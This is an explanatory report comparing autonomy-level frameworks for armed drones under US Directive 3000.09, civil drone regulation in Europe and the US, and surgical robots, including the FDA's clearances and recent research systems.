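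A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets, time its shot and steer itself to the target. A homing missile can therefore be semi-autonomous even though nobody controls it after launch. Human Rights Watch (2023) also placed remotely operated armed drones in this category.

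An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. If an operator can step in and stop an engagement, the weapon is called an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but it still counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Not required if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
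| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Required, with exemptions for some defences against objects such as incoming missiles |
| Autonomous without such supervision | The weapon | Required, with an exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |

Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must do so before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

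A semi-autonomous weapon does not need this extra review, but it still needs testing and a legal review. Its design must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not number those levels, and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and its use.

The category therefore determines what officials have to do, although the directive is internal policy, not a statute. Technical sophistication matters much less. The Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun from around 1980, meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because it can select and engage incoming missiles by itself. Global Hawk has no weapons, so it falls outside the categories.

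The 2023 revision kept this basic structure. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a working group and a flowchart of go/no-go decisions, without major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch considered it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. A clear boundary is easier to administer than a vague one, but it doesn't settle whether the weapons beyond it should exist.

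The wording may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the policy's latest update. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

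Critics disagree about how much to rewrite the definitions. Just Security published an argument in July for tightening them without an overhaul, since people routinely confuse the existing categories. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would address a real gap, because if one program finds targets, another ranks them and a third assigns a drone to each, inspecting only the drone would miss most of the automation.

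### Grading an armed drone

Suppose a drone, by itself, takes off, avoids other aircraft, replans its route around a storm and finds a possible target. It then sends an image to an operator and fires only if the operator approves that strike.

On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the strike is level 5, like the X-45As' simulated attack, but the flying is level 7 or above, so no single level describes the whole drone. On the ACL, onboard replanning suggests roughly level 4, and the rating would be the same if the drone fired without human approval.

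Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the target and the drone has no mode in which it selects its own. If the drone loses its data link, it also must not select and engage a target that an authorised operator has not already selected. Changing one feature at a time shows that the two classifications have little to do with each other.

| Version of the drone | ACL level | Directive category |
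|---|---|---|
| A remote pilot flies it and approves each strike | 0 | Semi-autonomous |
| It flies itself, and a person approves each strike | About 4 | Semi-autonomous |
| It flies itself and selects targets, and a person can stop each strike | About 4 | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| It flies itself and selects targets, and nobody can stop a strike | About 4 | Autonomous |

Replacing the pilot with software raises the ACL level by about four but leaves the directive's category unchanged. Removing the approval changes the category without changing the ACL level. This might take only a small software change, but the drone would then need senior review unless an exemption applied.

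The directive's category also fails to account for the quality of the operator's approval. An operator who studies the image for ten minutes and one who accepts every suggestion within two seconds are both formally selecting targets. The requirement for appropriate human judgment is supposed to deal with the second operator, but the category is the same for both. The task force's complaint about levels applies here too, since a machine's label is a poor guide to how well a person works with it.

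### Civil drones

Civil aviation authorities have kept levels, but mainly for description. JARUS, an international group of these authorities, publishes non-binding recommendations. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) sets out the group's method for assessing automation in unmanned aircraft systems (UAS) and its effects on safety. The method applies levels 0 to 5 to individual functions.

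EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates the automation levels with airspeed. At level 0 the pilot works the throttle without an airspeed reading. At level 1 the system displays the speed and its limits, and at level 2 the pilot chooses a speed and the system adjusts the throttle. At level 3 the system chooses the speed while the pilot supervises. At level 4 the system alerts the pilot only if the speed passes a set limit, and at level 5 the pilot is not expected to monitor or intervene.

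This scale avoids the problem of rating a whole vehicle, because the same drone can be at level 4 for airspeed and level 1 for avoiding obstacles. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) says that "systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated." JARUS accepts that levels provide simple language but warns that they can oversimplify a complete system. It hopes the industry will think in terms of functions instead of levels, which is close to what the Pentagon's task force wanted.

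The same white paper sorts the levels into three groups, called legacy (0 to 2), machine-aided (3 and 4) and automated (5), and suggests linking the groups to classes of airspace. A drone's level could then affect where it may fly. The paper does not settle whether a level 3 aircraft could enter legacy airspace or would have to "downgrade" first. These are suggestions for future work, so for now a JARUS level creates no legal duty by itself.

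European law sorts drone operations by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation if they stay within limits on such things as weight, height and distance from people. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category and usually need an authorisation. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and its rules are similar to those for crewed aircraft.

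Within the specific category, duties do depend on a coarse scale of the kind that defenders of levels want, but it ranks risk instead of autonomy. Operators assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, which determines the operation's specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, from I to VI. Each SAIL corresponds to a maximum allowable rate of losing control of the drone, according to the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2025). A higher SAIL means stricter requirements for the design, the crew and the organisation.

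The European rules take autonomy into account at one point, where they exclude autonomous operations from the open category. They define an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a drone that follows a programmed route can stay in that category if its pilot can take over. This yes-or-no test does not depend on the drone's JARUS level.

The United States is still finishing its equivalent rules for routine flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its proposal, Part 108, in August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House regulatory review since July. The legal deadline is 7 December 2026.

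Under the proposal, the aircraft would largely fly themselves, and staff would oversee operations and intervene when necessary, instead of a traditional pilot flying each drone. But the proposal does not grade the aircraft by autonomy level. The duties depend on factors such as the aircraft's weight, the type of operation and the number of people below.

The proposal's disputed provisions would base right of way on an aircraft's equipment and location, regardless of how much of the flying the drone's software does. Ryan explains that a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Exceptions would cover aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, operators who want to fly beyond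 visual line of sight generally need a waiver or an exemption.

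## Levels of autonomy for surgical robots

Cars already had six numbered levels when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar set for medical robots, including powered prostheses as well as surgical machines. They offered it as one possible framework, "to stimulate discussions", in *Medical robotics*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. The editorial grew out of a meeting in Washington the year before. Most of its twelve authors were robotics researchers, but the group included a White House fellow and a science fiction writer.

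The levels for surgical robots are modeled on SAE's scale for cars. At SAE level 0, a person does all the driving. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, it needs no driver in those conditions, and at level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could.

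| Level | What the robot does | Example | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Teleoperated robot, even one that scales down the surgeon's hand movements | – |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or supports a person who stays in control throughout | Robot that restricts where the surgeon can move an instrument | The robot adds guidance of its own |
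| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a specific task that a person starts | Robot that sews where the surgeon has indicated | Control is discrete instead of continuous |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, from which a person selects or approves one | Powered leg prosthesis | The robot generates the plan |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | "Robotic resident" | The robot makes the medical decision |
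| 5. Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | "Robotic surgeon", which the authors called science fiction | No human is needed |

The top three levels have almost the same names as SAE's but use different criteria. A level 3 car is "conditional" because it needs a driver who is ready to take over, while a level 3 medical robot needs someone to choose or approve its strategy. Sheridan and Verplank's scale also considered human consent. SAE's levels all depend on how much of the driving is left to the person, but the medical criterion changes from continuous control to planning to medical judgment as the levels rise. A robot can therefore meet the criterion for a high level without meeting the one for the level below.

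### Testing the boundaries

A robot that mills a cavity in a thigh bone for a hip implant while the surgeon watches can be at level 2 or level 3, even if the cut is identical. It is at level 2 if the surgeon drew up the plan beforehand, because it performs a task that a person has defined and started. It is at level 3 if software produced the plan from a scan and the surgeon approved it.

*Surgery 4.0*, a paper on smart operating rooms, rates both this kind of milling and the lasers that reshape a cornea after the surgeon sets the parameters as level 4. That is hard to defend under the editorial's wording, which requires a level 4 robot to make medical decisions, because a laser that follows a surgeon's settings makes none. The higher rating seems to be based on the machine cutting the tissue itself, but a level 2 robot can do that too.

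Who made the plan may matter, because a surgeon who has worked out each cut will probably notice a wrong one sooner than a surgeon who has only approved the software's plan. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026), Heather Agler, a deputy director of the surgical devices office at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists deference to the machine among the risks of autonomy. But some of the danger in milling is unrelated to the plan, since a robot that loses track of where the bone is will cut in the wrong place at either level.

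The editorial's own example of level 3 is a worse fit. It is a powered leg that senses the wearer's desire to move and adjusts "without any direct attention from the wearer". The definition requires a person to select or approve the strategy, and someone who isn't paying attention to the leg does neither. If the desire to move counts as the selection, then the leg is either following its user's command, which is how the editorial describes a level 0 prosthesis, or performing a task that a person started, which is level 2. Level 1 also includes a leg device, which helps with balance. An advanced leg could therefore be placed at any of the four lowest levels.

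A different problem with the upper levels is how to account for the range of operations a robot can do. Yang and colleagues suggested that a level 5 robot might be able to do every operation that a general surgeon does. A robot that could remove an appendix with nobody in the room, but do nothing else, would have no clear place on the scale. SAE deals with this by reserving level 5 for cars that can drive anywhere, and ALFUS scores the mission and its surroundings separately from independence. Yang and colleagues did recognize that context matters. They called the range of medical tasks, environments and risks "practically limitless", and warned that level 3 could have very different implications for a home-assistance robot and a surgical one.

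### The cost of approval and the practice of medicine

The editorial was mainly concerned with how regulators would treat robots at higher levels of autonomy. Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA puts high-risk devices in Class III, and these generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Yang and colleagues thought some future robots might end up in Class III, and cited a survey of device companies to show what this would cost.

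According to the survey, bringing a device to market cost an average of $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through PMA. The 510(k) route took an average of 10 months from first filing to clearance, and the PMA route took an average of 54 months from first communication to market. The 510(k) figure leaves out any discussions before filing, so the real gap is probably smaller than 44 months. The editorial's text dates the survey to 2014, but its reference list gives 2010, so the figures may be older than they appear. The reference list also names a trade association as the publisher.

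Yang and colleagues also claimed that a robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, would be practising medicine. The FDA regulates devices but "generally does not regulate the practice of medicine", according to its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. Yang and colleagues suggested that the FDA could certify the safety of the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it does human surgeons.

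A robot that makes medical decisions can still fall under the FDA's authority. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and corrects it without asking a doctor, and some insulin pumps adjust their own doses. Agler gives both as examples of autonomous medical devices, and the FDA regulates them as devices. The argument for placing a robot outside the FDA's authority is stronger if the robot can do everything a general surgeon does. The FDA reviews a device for its intended uses, and such a robot would have too many to test one by one. The medical profession already handles that problem with human surgeons through licensing, since no examination covers every operation a surgeon will perform.

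### What the FDA has cleared

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, checked what levels of autonomy the robots on sale had reached. They searched two FDA databases for decisions since January 2015, and a third that lists individual devices. The last search was in December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. After the team grouped versions of the same machine, 49 robots remained.

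The team graded them on its own scale, Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), which it adapted from the editorial's levels and later work.

| Level | Yang and colleagues | LASR | Robots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Includes teleoperated robots | No robot at all | Left out |
| 1 | Robot guides a surgeon who has continuous control | Same, plus teleoperation and tremor filtering | 42 (86%) |
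| 2 | Robot performs a task that a person starts | Same, with preprogrammed actions | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Robot proposes strategies, or picks one for approval | Robot proposes strategies that the surgeon selects or revises | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | Robot makes medical decisions under supervision | Robot picks the best plan, surgeon approves it | 0 |
| 5 | No human needed | Robot picks and carries out a plan without approval | 0 |

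The two scales assign different levels to Intuitive's da Vinci, the most common surgical robot in the world. Surgeons control it from a console and used it for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. It is level 0 in the editorial's scheme if it only reproduces the surgeon's movements, but level 1 on LASR. A robot that picks a single plan and waits for approval is level 3 in the editorial's scheme and level 4 on LASR.

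The three level 3 robots take hair follicles for transplants, guide prostate biopsies and mill bone for knee and hip implants. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot, Think Surgical's TSolution One, at level 3 because its software designs a plan for each patient. If a surgeon designs the plan on screen instead, the robot belongs at level 2. They put AquaBeam at level 2; it cuts away prostate tissue with a waterjet after the treatment has been mapped.

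LASR grades each robot by its most autonomous capability. Senhance, a system for keyhole surgery, is at level 2, though Lee and colleagues list only one automated action for it, moving the camera. This raises the same problem as the armed drone, because one number describes a machine whose functions differ in autonomy.

Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but their table supports it only weakly. The FDA first cleared two of the three level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015. The newest robot above level 1, from 2023, is at level 2. Robotic bone milling is older still, since TSolution One descends from Robodoc, which surgeons in Sacramento used for a hip replacement in 1992. Bone was easier to start with because it is rigid and a surgeon can clamp it, whereas soft tissue stretches and slides. A robot's level is therefore a poor guide to how hard its task is.

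The review also suggests that a higher level does not lead to a stricter route to market. All three level 3 robots went through 510(k). Five of the 49 robots took the De Novo route, which is for moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on sale, and four of those five were at level 1. The route depended on whether a similar device existed. Lee and colleagues worry about "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each equivalent to the last, adds up to a very different machine. Clinical data from patients accompanied 13 of the 42 robots at level 1, three of the four at level 2 and all three at level 3, but with only seven robots above level 1, this increase could be due to chance.

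Clearances since the review have not raised the highest level of autonomy among cleared surgical robots. Alexander (2025), in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, reported the clearance of Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, both of which surgeons operate from a console. A smaller clearance, for Moon Surgical's Maestro, is more relevant to autonomy. Maestro uses machine learning to recognise a surgical instrument and moves the camera to keep it in view, which is a level 2 task on either scale.

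### Whether regulators use the levels

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and neither it nor the European Union assigns duties by numbered level of autonomy. Agler's slides show autonomy as an unnumbered line from "full human control" to "full autonomy". Autonomy can still affect a device's class, and Agler warns manufacturers that once they add it, "what was a Class II device may require PMA" (premarket approval). She also lists ways to reduce the new risks, including animal studies, clinical studies and tests of how people use the device.

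The FDA tells the public that a robotically assisted surgical device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. That description leaves little autonomy to divide into levels. It is true of da Vinci, but it is hard to apply to a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches a monitor.

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for surgical robots. Kelly (2026) reported in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the 50-page draft covers topics such as latency, control of the instruments, cybersecurity and training. Medmarc, an insurer of device makers, reported in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* that the draft excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room. The FDA discussed both kinds at a public workshop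 on 2 and 3 December 2026, with terminology on the agenda. It has not adopted levels of autonomy so far, though it still could.

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission on medical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, explain that it divides autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This works well for the bone-milling robot. The surgeon selects the plan, the robot executes it and both monitor the cut, leaving only the source of the plan unclear. However, the report is only guidance, and it doesn't impose extra duties on more autonomous machines. Lee and colleagues also criticise it for focusing on technical measures and neglecting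 how surgeons and robots work together.

European device law also sorts products by risk, but one of its rules depends on something close to autonomy. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a therapeutic device belongs in the highest class if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. Like the European test for autonomous drone flights, the rule is yes-or-no. A surgical robot that diagnosed a problem during an operation and changed the treatment accordingly might belong in that class.

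The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their risks, "level of autonomy" and context of use. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. But the Act has no scale for autonomy, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how much oversight a given robot needs. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that these requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

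### Research robots

The editorial's example of level 2 was STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot. In 2016 its developers used it to sew together pieces of pig intestine, first outside the body and then in four living pigs. People made small adjustments in about 40% of the trials. A 2022 version did the same job through keyhole incisions, again in four pigs. This version is at level 3 because its software generated plans for the operator to choose from.

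STAR relied on planning software written by engineers and on markers that helped it track the tissue. SRT-H, which a team led by Johns Hopkins University described in 2025, learned from recorded demonstrations instead. One neural network processes images of the scene and generates an instruction in ordinary language, such as to grab the gallbladder or correct a bad grip, and a second turns it into movement. The researchers had SRT-H clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human intervention.

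The robot's level is debatable. Level 2 fits because clipping and cutting is one stage of an operation, which a person decided to start. But the robot also identified the duct and chose where to cut it, without anyone approving those choices. In a patient, mistaking one duct for another is among the most serious errors a surgeon can make in this operation, so these choices are arguably medical decisions, which would make the robot level 4. Level 2 is the better label because the robot did not decide what treatment was needed, but the scale fits this case poorly. The test was easier than surgery on a patient because the gallbladders came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

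Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a control program on the recordings and ran it on two robot arms, which operated on four more live rabbits with an energized electrosurgical tool. The robot completed three of the four operations.

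A surgeon supervised the robot and told it when to move between the phases of approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the place to cut and cutting. The researchers had meant software to switch between phases, but it failed with the camera they used in the live operations. The robot is at level 2 either way, since the scale treats starting one long task the same as starting four short ones. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. They found that training the program on dead rabbits first made no difference to its decisions in live ones, which is a reason to be cautious about the gallbladder results.

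Headlines are a poor guide to a surgical robot's level of autonomy. In July 2026, humanoid robots operated on two pigs. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) reported this as surgery without doctors in the room. The robots were at level 0 on the editorial's scale because surgeons were controlling them remotely.

More autonomous machines may follow. In August 2026 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, announced up to $175.3 million in funding over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.
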